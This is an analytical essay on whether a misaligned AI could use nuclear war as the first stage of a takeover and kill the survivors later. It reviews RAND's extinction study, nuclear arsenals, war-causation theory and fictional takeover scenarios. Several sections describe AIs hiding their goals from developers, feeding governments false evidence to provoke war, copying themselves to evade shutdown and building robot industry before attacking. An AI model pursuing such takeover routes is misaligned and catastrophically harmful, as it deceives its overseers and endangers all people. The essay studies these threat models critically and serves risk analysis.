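# Nuclear war as the first stage of an AI takeover, with the survivors killed later

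## Background: AI takeover, extinction and what nuclear war leaves behind

In some accounts of how artificial intelligence could end human control of the world, an AI system first causes a nuclear war that breaks governments, armed forces and competing AI projects, and later kills the scattered survivors by disease, machines or hunger. These accounts hold only if the war makes the survivors easier to kill and an AI would have reason to choose this order over another.

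### Takeover, extinction and disempowerment

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be conscious or hostile. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace the danger to the fact that extra resources and continued operation can help a system towards a goal that has nothing to do with either. They add that this does not mean every capable system must seek power. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of the people in it. A preparatory war is a nuclear war that serves to weaken resistance before a later stage and that its instigator does not expect to kill everyone. The second stage is whatever the AI does afterwards to kill or subdue the survivors.

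Extinction means the death of every human. Disempowerment means the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people remain alive. If governments and companies handed one decision after another to AI systems until they could not realistically take those decisions back, people might go on living, even in comfort, but Sienicki and Sienicki would still count this as permanent disempowerment. Extinction also ends human control, but it can happen without an AI takeover. If a group of people used an obedient AI to build a weapon that killed everyone, including themselves, no AI would have seized power.

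Public discussion often doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. People who work on AI quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability of an AI catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species* that the scholarly term "existential risk" also covers both irrecoverable collapse and extinction, and that only some global catastrophes would end in extinction. A high p(doom) is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone would survive.

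Many writers expect an AI takeover to lead to human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines loss of control as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals at odds with our collective interests, and says extinction is the likely result. It lists war between great powers as a separate danger, but in the preparatory-war scenario the war is a step in the loss of control.

Extinction is harder to argue for than disaster, because people live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some of them would adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, bodily survival and adaptation would all fail, and that evidence for one step of the argument does not support the others. A convincing account of how an AI might start a nuclear war would therefore leave most of the argument for extinction unsupported.

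### The arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In January 2026 they held an estimated 12,187 warheads, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of these belong to military stockpiles. The other 2,442 are retired and await dismantlement, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI lists 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads as deployed with missiles and aircraft, and the rest are in central storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. A war that began without long preparation would mainly use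 the roughly 4,000 deployed warheads, so assuming that all 12,000 would be used is close to assuming the worst case.

These estimates have become harder to check because New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). The next month, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia's stockpile held approximately 4,600 warheads; Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is more accurate. A difference of that size matters little here. The two countries together own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, and China, whose arsenal is growing fastest, has around 620. The world total peaked at over 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The Nuclear Weapons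 Ban Monitor estimates that the usable weapons of 2026 still have a combined yield of more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs.

What survives a nuclear war depends on the targets as well as the number of warheads. Counterforce targeting aims at an enemy's weapons and bases, such as the three large fields of missile silos in northern China. In 2025 the United States finished the first B61-13, a bomb meant for hardened and large-area military sites. Countervalue targeting aims at cities and industry. A purely counterforce exchange would spare much of the urban population in the first days, along with the factories and power stations, while a countervalue exchange would destroy all of these, including whatever industry an AI might need.

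### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, put the extinction claim to a direct test in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. The study has since found its way into the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, gave his own account of it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

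Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. To try to disprove this, they worked through how an AI might exploit three dangers commonly regarded as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change). Only the death of the whole species counted as success for the AI, not the collapse of society. They asked only whether an AI could succeed and didn't consider whether it would try. They gave no probability because they doubted that forecasts of human extinction from AI help anyone make policy.

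In this kind of test, one sound scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one shows only that three capable people, looking at three means, did not find it. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objected that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to those three, and that an AI could take control with far fewer deaths and kill the survivors later.

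On nuclear weapons the team's answer was the firmest. The researchers considered AI with an official place in launch decisions, AI that misleads the people who make them, and AI with unauthorised control of the weapons. They found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Vermeer goes further and grants the AI every one of the 12,000-plus warheads. He still expects survivors, for reasons that have to do with physical quantities:

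- People are too many and too spread out for the explosions to reach all of them directly.
- Even if the AI chose the most fuel-dense places on the planet, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The first and third points are strong because they rest on the size of the planet and the number of weapons. The comparison with the meteor is weaker. It shows that the darkening would be milder than one that some animals survived, but not how many people would find food in the meantime. Vermeer writes only that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would "most likely" fall short. The report's wording, as quoted by the Existential Risk Observatory, is that "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk". The word "single" is an important qualification here, because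 in the two-stage scenario the winter is only the first stage.

The results for the other two means were less comforting. For pathogens, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. Vermeer's article goes a little further, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat. In both, the obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, so the AI would need another way to reach them.

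Ordinary climate change, even if an AI sped it up, would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide would leave no habitable refuge. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, but describes AI's role in it as unclear. So the hypothesis held fully only for nuclear weapons.

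RAND mostly treated the three means one at a time, but The Sociable quotes two of the report's remarks on combining them. One is that a realistic adversary might use several methods together. The other is that a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear strikes hit the surviving population centres. Disease would then do most of the killing before the nuclear strikes, which is the reverse of a war-first scenario. RAND also warns that a much smaller population in a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so extinction could remain a high risk even with a viable number of people alive. That warning fits war-first scenarios better, although it was about natural catastrophes. A hostile AI would be a worse catastrophe, provided that it was still working after the war.

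### What an AI bent on extinction would need

The team identified four things without which, in its judgement, an AI's attempt at extinction would fail:

1. The AI must have extinction as an objective.
2. It must gain control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as launch systems or chemical plants.
3. It must be able to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
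4. It must be able to keep going without people to maintain it.

An AI would meet RAND's condition even if it decided to kill everyone only as a step towards some other goal. But the condition excludes accidents. In Vermeer's view, none of the extinction scenarios could happen without intent, and an AI that started a nuclear war by accident would have no plan for killing the survivors.

AI is still some way from controlling physical systems in practice, at least where nuclear weapons are concerned. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, but specialists assume that it mainly supports them through tasks such as predictive maintenance, training simulations and routine monitoring, and plays little part in launch authority or targeting. Secrecy makes this hard to confirm. AI seems closer to being capable of persuasion and concealment, and Vermeer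 notes that developers have already observed AI capable of scheming and deception.

The fourth requirement is the biggest obstacle to a plan that starts with nuclear war. Each of RAND's scenarios leaves some people alive at first, so the AI would have to take further action to cause extinction while society was falling apart. In the pathogen scenario, RAND argues that after enough deaths the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down, because nobody would be left to run it. A nuclear war would cause the same problem sooner, since it would wreck power stations and factories as well as kill the people who repair them. The AI would have to keep running despite that damage before it could start killing the survivors.

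The word "currently" limits the argument to AI that depends on human labour. The argument would not apply to an AI with machines that could power, repair and replace its hardware. RAND's finding is therefore best read as a demanding condition that the scenario must meet.

### The arithmetic of completeness

With about eight billion people on Earth, even a very high death rate would leave many survivors. Vermeer gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99 per cent of humanity, which would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

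| Share of humanity killed | Survivors, from 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion |
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* gives a best guess that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Below roughly that level, failed harvests and random natural shocks might kill the remaining groups even if no one attacked them.

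The last row of the table comes from forecasting, which needs questions that somebody could settle. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 therefore counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. Its participants were specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion beneath it, the median superforecaster gave nuclear extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.074 per cent and the median domain expert 0.55 per cent. For a nuclear catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 4 and 8 per cent. Dividing one median by the other is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters expected roughly one such catastrophe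 in fifty to end in extinction, and experts about one in fifteen.

Neither figure is very reliable as a measurement. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how much the same effect changed the experts' answers. The tournament's nuclear question was also about extinction caused by nuclear weapons and didn't include an adversary that would go on killing afterwards. Still, the forecasts support RAND's view that a nuclear war on its own would probably leave far more than 5,000 people alive.

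The table can also be used to estimate how much killing a war would leave for the second stage. Getting from eight billion people to the tournament's threshold of 5,000 takes a reduction by a factor of 1.6 million, or a little over six successive cuts of 90 per cent. A war that, together with the famine after it, killed nine people in ten would supply one of those cuts. The AI would then have to kill 99.9994 per cent of the 800 million survivors to reach the threshold. A war that killed half of humanity would supply less than a third of one cut. Measured in these cuts, even a terrible preparatory war would achieve little of the reduction, so most of its value to an AI would have to lie in the damage to people's ability to resist and recover. The calculation also understates the AI's task, because it treats every survivor as equally easy to reach, when those still alive after each cut would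 tend to be the hardest to kill.

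## The roles nuclear war can play in a takeover scenario

Even a terrible nuclear war would probably leave hundreds of millions of people alive, so an AI bent on extinction could not rely on war alone. Takeover scenarios include several other uses for nuclear weapons, which make very different demands on the AI.

### Five roles

- A killing blow is a war that the AI starts because it expects the war to kill everyone. It plans no second stage.
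- A preparatory war weakens armed forces, governments and rival AI projects ahead of a second stage.
- A strike on shelters follows a pandemic. Disease has already killed most people, and the AI uses nuclear weapons against those who have sealed themselves off.
- A threat that nobody carries out can still gain the AI something, such as a treaty, a share of power or more time.
- Human retaliation is nuclear fire that states direct at the AI, its machines or its human allies, and that the AI would rather have avoided.

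A nuclear war that leaves survivors could be the planned first stage of a takeover or a failed attempt to kill everyone, depending on what the AI expected to happen next. An AI that planned a second stage would have protected machines and power supplies beforehand, whereas one that expected the war to kill everyone would have had no reason to, and might have nothing left to use against the survivors.

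RAND's finding on nuclear weapons is evidence against nuclear war as the killing blow, but it doesn't rule out the other roles. RAND's idea of combining a pathogen with nuclear strikes is similar to using nuclear weapons against shelters.

These roles also differ in who has to launch the weapons. In a preparatory war, states can launch them with their own crews and for what they believe are their own reasons, so the AI needs influence over governments more than control of weapons. To hit shelters after a pandemic, the AI needs working launchers when most of their operators are dead or in hiding. If the AI only threatens a strike, the target only has to believe the threat.

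### Wars that states start for their own reasons

An AI could also benefit from a war it did nothing to cause. A war fits this description if it would have happened without the AI's involvement.

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt describes how such a war might start. He uses "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research, so that military technology changes much faster than it does now. He borrows his framework from the political scientist James Fearon, who reasoned that because war is wasteful, for any war there should be some settlement that would leave both sides better off. Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might still fail to reach it.

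The most important cause of war here is the commitment problem. Suppose one state is about to acquire a weapon that would let it dominate another. The weaker state might gladly make concessions in return for a promise that its rival will never use the weapon, but it has no reason to trust the promise, so it may attack while it still can. States keep many of their promises today because they will have to deal with each other again and can punish cheating. A state that got far enough ahead in AI would no longer have to fear punishment. The same logic applies to any technology that would let one side destroy the other's ability to strike back, and the incentive to attack would exist before the technology was ready.

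Fearon's other reasons for war are private information and indivisible issues. A state may be unable to prove that it has a military advantage without losing it, and faster research would probably make such secrets more common and more valuable. Indivisible issues are disputes that allow no compromise. Cotton-Barratt thinks they rarely cause wars, but he can imagine a war over AI if one side refused to let anyone build powerful systems and another insisted on building them.

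Leaders can also blunder into war. They would have to judge weapons that did not exist a year earlier, under stress and without precedent. A dictator who expected AI to keep him in power without human supporters would have less reason to care that a nuclear war was unpopular. National pride could block a settlement that required giving up some sovereignty.

Cotton-Barratt starts with a deliberately crude estimate of the danger. If we knew only that AI would upset the present balance, we might think a tenfold fall in the yearly risk of nuclear war as likely as a tenfold rise. If the present risk is *p*, the average of 0.1*p* and 10*p* is 5.05*p*, so the expected risk would be about five times the present risk. The tenfold figures are only an illustration, and he says he is not very confident in any particular estimate. But he expects the dangers to grow before people trust AI tools enough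 to let them inspect arsenals or negotiate treaties.

The commitment problem is worst if AI threatens each side's ability to retaliate, and specialists have not settled whether it would. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) discusses whether artificial general intelligence would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

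In a footnote, Cotton-Barratt sets aside nuclear war that a misaligned AI starts on purpose, because he thinks the mechanisms are quite different. They may overlap more than he suggests. An AI that wanted a war would have much less to do if governments already feared that a rival was about to overtake them permanently. It could exaggerate a fear that had some basis in fact, and afterwards people might not be able to tell whether the war would have happened anyway.

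Timing is the main difference for the AI between causing a nuclear war and taking advantage of one that states start. If the AI causes the war, it can wait until it has machines and power in safe places. A war that states start could come years too early and destroy the computers the AI runs on, but the AI would not need to control the weapons or plot to get them fired.

The war could also come before any misaligned AI exists to exploit it. Cotton-Barratt expects that a nuclear war would leave many people alive and most technological knowledge intact, and that the surviving powers would be more frightened and hostile. They would have more reason to rush towards powerful AI and would develop it less carefully. The war would then be a partial cause of a later takeover, even though no AI had planned the war.

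### Clymer's story: war, then disease

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), a story by an AI safety researcher, offers the easiest way to examine the war-first plan. In it, a fictional American company called OpenEye owns an AI called U3. Training gives U3 goals nobody intended, which it hides while doing the company's research. By spring 2026, U3 controls OpenEye's data centres and has let foreign intelligence services acquire copies of it. Other copies run on hardware it has quietly bought with its own earnings.

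U3 has little time because competing AI systems are only months behind. One of them, Claudius, accuses it of being misaligned, but officials dismiss the charge because lagging companies have an incentive to slow the leader down. U3 decides to break industrial society with engineered diseases and then rebuild faster than anyone else.

If U3 relied on disease alone, it would be vulnerable to attack. The disease would not reach the crews of nuclear submarines or pilots rushed into shelters, and what remained of the old armed forces could bomb U3's factories before it had built up much industry. U3 could go ahead without a nuclear war and expects it would still win, but it wants the great powers to fight first because this would improve its odds.

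U3 feeds the American and Chinese governments false evidence of each other's intentions and provokes a clash near Taiwan. Congress authorises the use of force. American missiles hit data centres and military bases in China, and some Chinese missiles get through to targets in Hawaii, Guam, Alaska and California. Within two weeks both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles, and their navies and air bases are badly weakened.

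U3 had hoped for a full-scale nuclear war. It does not get one, because security officials are suspicious of how the fighting began and a nuclear exchange looks less and less likely. It releases the diseases anyway, two weeks into the war. (Clymer dates the start of the war to July 2026 and the outbreak to June.)

The United States and China now make an emergency treaty against the common danger. When a fifth of the world's population is dead, U3 reveals itself and offers governments vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender. Russia accepts. American and Chinese forces then launch nuclear missiles at Russian cities and destroy much of their infrastructure. They also fire their few remaining long-range missiles at U3's suspected bases, many of which are decoys.

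In the story, people chose to launch the nuclear strikes, and their target was a country that had just gone over to the AI. U3 tried to start a preparatory war but got only the conventional part of it, followed by human retaliation. The conventional war helped U3 by using up missiles that could have been fired at its bases. But it left the nuclear arsenals in the hands of governments that soon knew who their enemy was. It also did not divide those governments for long, and they were working together within weeks.

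By January 2027 only 3 per cent of humanity, or about 240 million people, is alive. Reducing humanity to 5,000 survivors would take about six successive cuts of 90 per cent, and the deaths so far amount to about one and a half of them. U3's human followers round up people starving in attics and basements. By 2031 robots outnumber human workers, and U3 could kill everyone left.

In Clymer's story, the AI U3 chooses not to kill the survivors. It retains a trace of its early ethical training, which is enough to make it use the few resources needed to keep them alive. They live in glass domes, some of them happily, but have no say in anything important, so the story ends in disempowerment rather than extinction. The story asserts that U3 could have finished the killing but never shows how, so it offers little help with the hardest part of a case for extinction.

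Clymer calls the story neither a prediction nor pure fantasy, and he interrupts it to warn that his guesses are "probably wildly off". He was 22 at the time and had not seriously studied biology since high school. The dates he gave for the war and the plague have passed without either happening.

Clymer also asks readers who find a flaw in the plan to remember that an AI would have vastly more thinking power than a blogger on a Sunday afternoon. That is a fair reason to be humble about what such an AI could do, but it doesn't support this particular order of events, because an AI too clever for Clymer to predict might just as well skip the war.

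*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how well the American government could detect and handle AI emergencies, had already mentioned this opening move. In its main takeover story, an AI causes a pandemic that passes for a natural outbreak or a terrorist attack. The disruption makes it harder for the government to detect the AI or respond to it. Further pandemics and famine then greatly reduce the population.

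Wasil and colleagues think this exact story is quite unlikely. They suggest that a capable AI would find better plans, "perhaps first by instigating a great power conflict", but they don't say whether the conflict would be nuclear. In their main story, the first pandemic weakens governments, which is what Clymer's AI wants a war to do. An AI might therefore have good reason to weaken governments before it attacks everyone, but no particular reason to use nuclear weapons to do it.

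### Skynet and Turchin's three steps

The best-known scenario in which an AI starts a nuclear war and then kills the survivors comes from fiction. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, an American defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware, and the people in charge try to switch it off. Skynet fires missiles at Russia, counting on Russia to retaliate against the United States. The war kills most of humanity, and Skynet's machines then hunt the survivors or use them for forced labour. The films are less clear about what Skynet expected the war to achieve. A character in the first film says that Skynet decided on extermination in a microsecond, which suggests that it meant the war to kill everyone and improvised the second stage.

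Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, thinks an AI takeover is unlikely to begin Skynet-style, because nuclear forces are cautious and would be too afraid of hacking to put an AI in charge of their weapons. In his own scenario, the AI reaches the weapons less directly.

Turchin wrote his account in reply to a different one, which he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. In that account, a superintelligent AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, work unnoticed, kill everyone at once and then run the world without people. Many readers find both the superintelligence and the machines hard to believe. Turchin therefore supposes that neither is possible and asks whether an AI could still kill everyone, leaving aside why it would want to.

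His AI begins by taking over one country. It might advise a puppet leader, run an electronic system of government or stage a military coup. It hides behind human rulers because other countries would react badly if they knew an AI was in charge. If the country has nuclear weapons, the AI gains control of them even though nobody decided to hand them over.

Next the AI builds robots that build more robots. Turchin guesses that this would take around a year and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. The AI is most vulnerable at this stage, because its robot industry has to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. That is hard to hide, and any state that understood what was happening could bomb it. The delay would also give rival AIs time to take over other countries.

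The AI attacks everyone only once the robots can manage without people. Disease kills most people, nuclear weapons destroy hardened bunkers and anything that could be used to retaliate, and drone swarms kill the survivors.

In this plan, the AI uses nuclear weapons to strike shelters and to disarm its enemies. A preparatory war also aims to disarm enemies, but here the disarming is part of the final attack, and the AI fires the weapons itself. Turchin has the AI become self-sufficient before the war, whereas Skynet, he points out, starts its war so early that it damages its own ability to build robots.

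The disarming strike looks like a weak point. The United States and Russia own most of the world's usable warheads, so an AI that had secretly taken over any other country would have too few to disarm them both, and one that had taken over either of them would still face the other. If an AI could use robots to build an economy the size of the world's without provoking an attack, it would already be so strong that nuclear weapons might add little.

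### Scenarios in which no nuclear war happens

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AIs want a war but fail to get one. By late 2027 two misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese, have gained influence in more than a dozen governments and control over a good deal of military technology. They put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. Waiting would lower their chance, because the United States has far more computing power and is using it to improve its own AI, Elara-3, which is on the human side.

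The crisis comes when Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the attack a defensive measure to slow American AI development. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. This is an example of Cotton-Barratt's commitment problem, since these governments expect the United States to dominate them and are acting while they still can. The misaligned AIs have stirred up a fear of American domination that already existed.

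American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them not to, arguing that AIs are behind much of this and do not fear retaliation as human leaders do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. The misaligned AIs conclude that they probably cannot push the conflict far enough to "cripple society's defenses against an AI takeover", so they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

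If the war the AIs wanted had turned nuclear, it would have served as preparation for their takeover. In the scenario, states threaten nuclear war, but it never happens. The AIs rely on their own conventional and biological weapons in the negotiations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, comments that the sequence feels a bit too fast and too optimistic to him, and that a third world war might have broken out instead. He still takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

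In AI 2027, the project's earlier scenario, fear of war helps the AI much more than a war would. In the ending where the United States keeps racing, an AI called Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Chinese AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries let AI plan special industrial zones free of the usual regulations, and by the end of 2028 these zones are producing a million robots a month.

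The AIs do not want to fight each other, so they then arrange a peace and merge their aims in a single successor. In 2030 the successor kills most people with biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines. The arms race has given the AI its own industry, much of which a real nuclear war might have destroyed.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also leave nuclear war out of the extinction story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, judging by SuperSummary's chapter summaries. Their AI, Sable, does have a motive that could fit a preparatory war. It has sabotaged rival companies but cannot reach some military AI laboratories because their networks have no outside connection. It wants to weaken human control while keeping the infrastructure it still depends on.

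Sable chooses a virus that causes cancer. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and robots take the place of the dead. Sable later becomes superintelligent and either kills the remaining people deliberately or makes the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of its industry. In this scenario, too, the first stage is a disease, which leaves the data centres running.

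The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no nuclear war, but that is little evidence about whether an AI could use one. In *Resources for Part II*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. They add in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they picked an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. They also point out that each choice in a story may seem plausible, but a few of them together make the whole path very unlikely. For example, if five steps each have a 70 per cent chance, the chance that all five happen is about 17 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to any scenario that starts with nuclear war, because the war is one more step that has to succeed.

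News coverage also gives nuclear war a small part. Axios listed biological and chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure and the centralisation of power as the routes to catastrophe that worry experts. It mentioned nuclear war only in a remark by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Skynet is the only AI in these scenarios that brings about a nuclear war before the rest of the killing. Clymer and the AI Futures Project each imagine AIs that want the great powers to fight, but in both cases officials become suspicious or hold back before the war turns nuclear. This is weak evidence of how informed writers expect governments to behave, because there are only a few such stories and their authors talk to each other. Clymer, for instance, thanks Kokotajlo for conversations that inspired his story.

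| Scenario | Order of stages | Role of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* films | Nuclear war; machines hunt or enslave survivors | Apparently a killing blow that falls short |
| Turchin | Takeover of one country; robot industry; disease, nuclear weapons and drones | Strike on shelters and on forces that could retaliate |
| Wasil and colleagues | First pandemic; further pandemics and famine; rebuilding | None in the main story; a great-power conflict is a possible first step |
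| Clymer | Conventional war; disease; human nuclear strikes; AI rebuilds and keeps some people alive | Preparatory war hoped for; human retaliation in fact |
| AI 2027 | Arms race; robot industry; peace between AIs; biological weapons; drones | None; fear of a first strike speeds up the arms race |
| SuperSummary, on Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Sabotage of rivals; disease; robots replace workers; superintelligence; extinction | None |
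| AI Futures Project | AIs spread through governments; limited conventional strikes; negotiated deal | World war wanted but avoided; nuclear threat never carried out |

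## What a nuclear war would break: armed forces, governments and rival AI projects

An AI might want the great powers to fight each other because powers at full strength could still defeat it. The argument for a preparatory war has three premises:

1. Intact states could find the AI's bases and destroy them.
2. A nuclear exchange would take that ability away.
3. The AI would lose less in the war than the states would.

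Whether the AI would lose less depends mostly on how much of its hardware and supplies would survive. The other two premises concern human institutions and are in some tension with each other. The AI has little reason to risk a war unless governments are good at fighting it, but if they are, a war has to do a great deal of damage before the AI is safe from them.

### How well intact governments could fight an AI

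*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four tabletop exercises that RAND began in spring 2025 to find out what American officials would do. In the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, about a dozen people at a time played members of the National Security Council, which advises the president on war and security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

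In the first half of the game, an unknown attacker has taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents are spreading worldwide and have started to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

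All four groups argued about who was behind the first attack, especially whether it was China. The answer mattered because the best responses were incompatible. Players said a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for the United States to mobilise quickly to forestall China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread.

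Once players learned that the enemy was an AI, every group wanted to shut down the infected machines, but players thought the government had little ability to do so. They also wanted to strike back at the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response.

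The games lasted two hours and needed no preparation, and the organisers had decided in advance that the AI agents would spread successfully. They are therefore only weak evidence that governments would lose, though they are good evidence of what officials think they lack.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study and also worked on these exercises, considers three drastic responses the United States could try alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics on the ground, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI that hunts the rogue one. He expects none of them to work reliably. He roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment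 inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. He left out direct attacks on power stations and computing sites because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

But software can be in many places at once. Current models already run across several data centres, as Vox notes in an article on Vermeer's work, and a rogue AI trying to avoid a shutdown would quickly copy itself to any server it could reach.

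Governments would do better against an AI that had started to build its own industry. Factories, power plants and mines are large and fixed in place, and armed forces have long experience bombing them. Turchin considers this the stage at which an AI is most vulnerable. So the first premise is weak while the AI exists only as software, but much stronger once it has bases, if governments can tell which buildings belong to it. A preparatory war would mainly have to protect the AI during the months or years it spends building.

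### Armed forces

Counterforce strikes would hit missile silos, submarine ports, bomber bases and command posts. According to Time, the United States keeps 400 long-range missiles in hardened silos several miles apart across the Great Plains. An attacker would have to aim at each silo separately, and two warheads per silo would take 800, or about a fifth of all deployed warheads in the world. Many of the missiles might be launched before the warheads arrived, but this would hardly matter to the AI, since missiles already fired at Russia could not be used against it.

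Countervalue strikes on cities and industry would do less immediate damage to armed forces but would stop them from replacing what they lose. In Clymer's story, the old armies can no longer find experts to repair or manufacture their equipment, and they lose vehicles faster than they can make new ones, while the AI's production grows. If the fight against the AI lasted for years, losing repair shops, refineries and munitions plants could matter more than losing missile silos.

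Much would survive either kind of attack. The best-protected weapons are on submarines at sea. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) explains why even a very capable AI might fail to disarm a nuclear power. Submarines can hide in a vast ocean, and the physics of sound in churning water limits how well any acoustic sensor can detect them. The United States also divides its nuclear weapons between submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, and keeps them off any network that an attacker could hack. Goldstein and Salib are not certain that this protection would last. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where submarines are, among the breakthroughs that might upset nuclear deterrence. But an AI that could find submarines could also help destroy them itself, so it would have less need for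 a war between states.

Aircraft, ships and troops away from their bases would also survive. Governments usually disperse their forces when they expect an attack, so an AI that stirred up a crisis over several weeks would give them a reason to do so. A surprise war would destroy more forces at their bases, but it is harder to see how an AI could start one between governments that had no quarrel.

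The surviving forces would be dangerous to an AI. A single missile submarine can carry dozens of warheads, enough to destroy a small industry if the crew knew where it was. But the crew would need somebody to find the targets and tell them the locations, as well as food, spare parts and eventually a port. In Clymer's story, satellites go dark just as analysts are using them to look for the AI's bases. Nuclear war could do similar damage to the people and equipment that find targets, which would protect the AI even from weapons that survived.

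States outside the war would keep far more. If the United States and Russia fired or lost all their warheads, the other seven nuclear states would still have roughly 1,650 between them. Britain and France might well have joined in, but China, India and Pakistan might not have. Many countries without nuclear weapons also have air forces that could bomb a factory. Famine and the collapse of trade would weaken them, but more slowly than bombs. For the second premise to hold in full, the war would have to draw in nearly every state that could attack the AI's bases. Otherwise the AI would have to hide from the states left out or win them over.

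### Governments after the war

Governments have planned for the death of their leaders since early in the Cold War. American law lists who succeeds the president, and several states have built shelters from which officials could keep governing. RAND's players asked for similar preparations against an AI, including secure communications and backup systems for finance, food and health care, which suggests that they did not trust the existing ones. Some governments have also made it harder for an attacker to destroy their records. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* mentions that Ukraine expanded its digital public services during Russia's attacks. Estonia stores government data abroad in a "data embassy".

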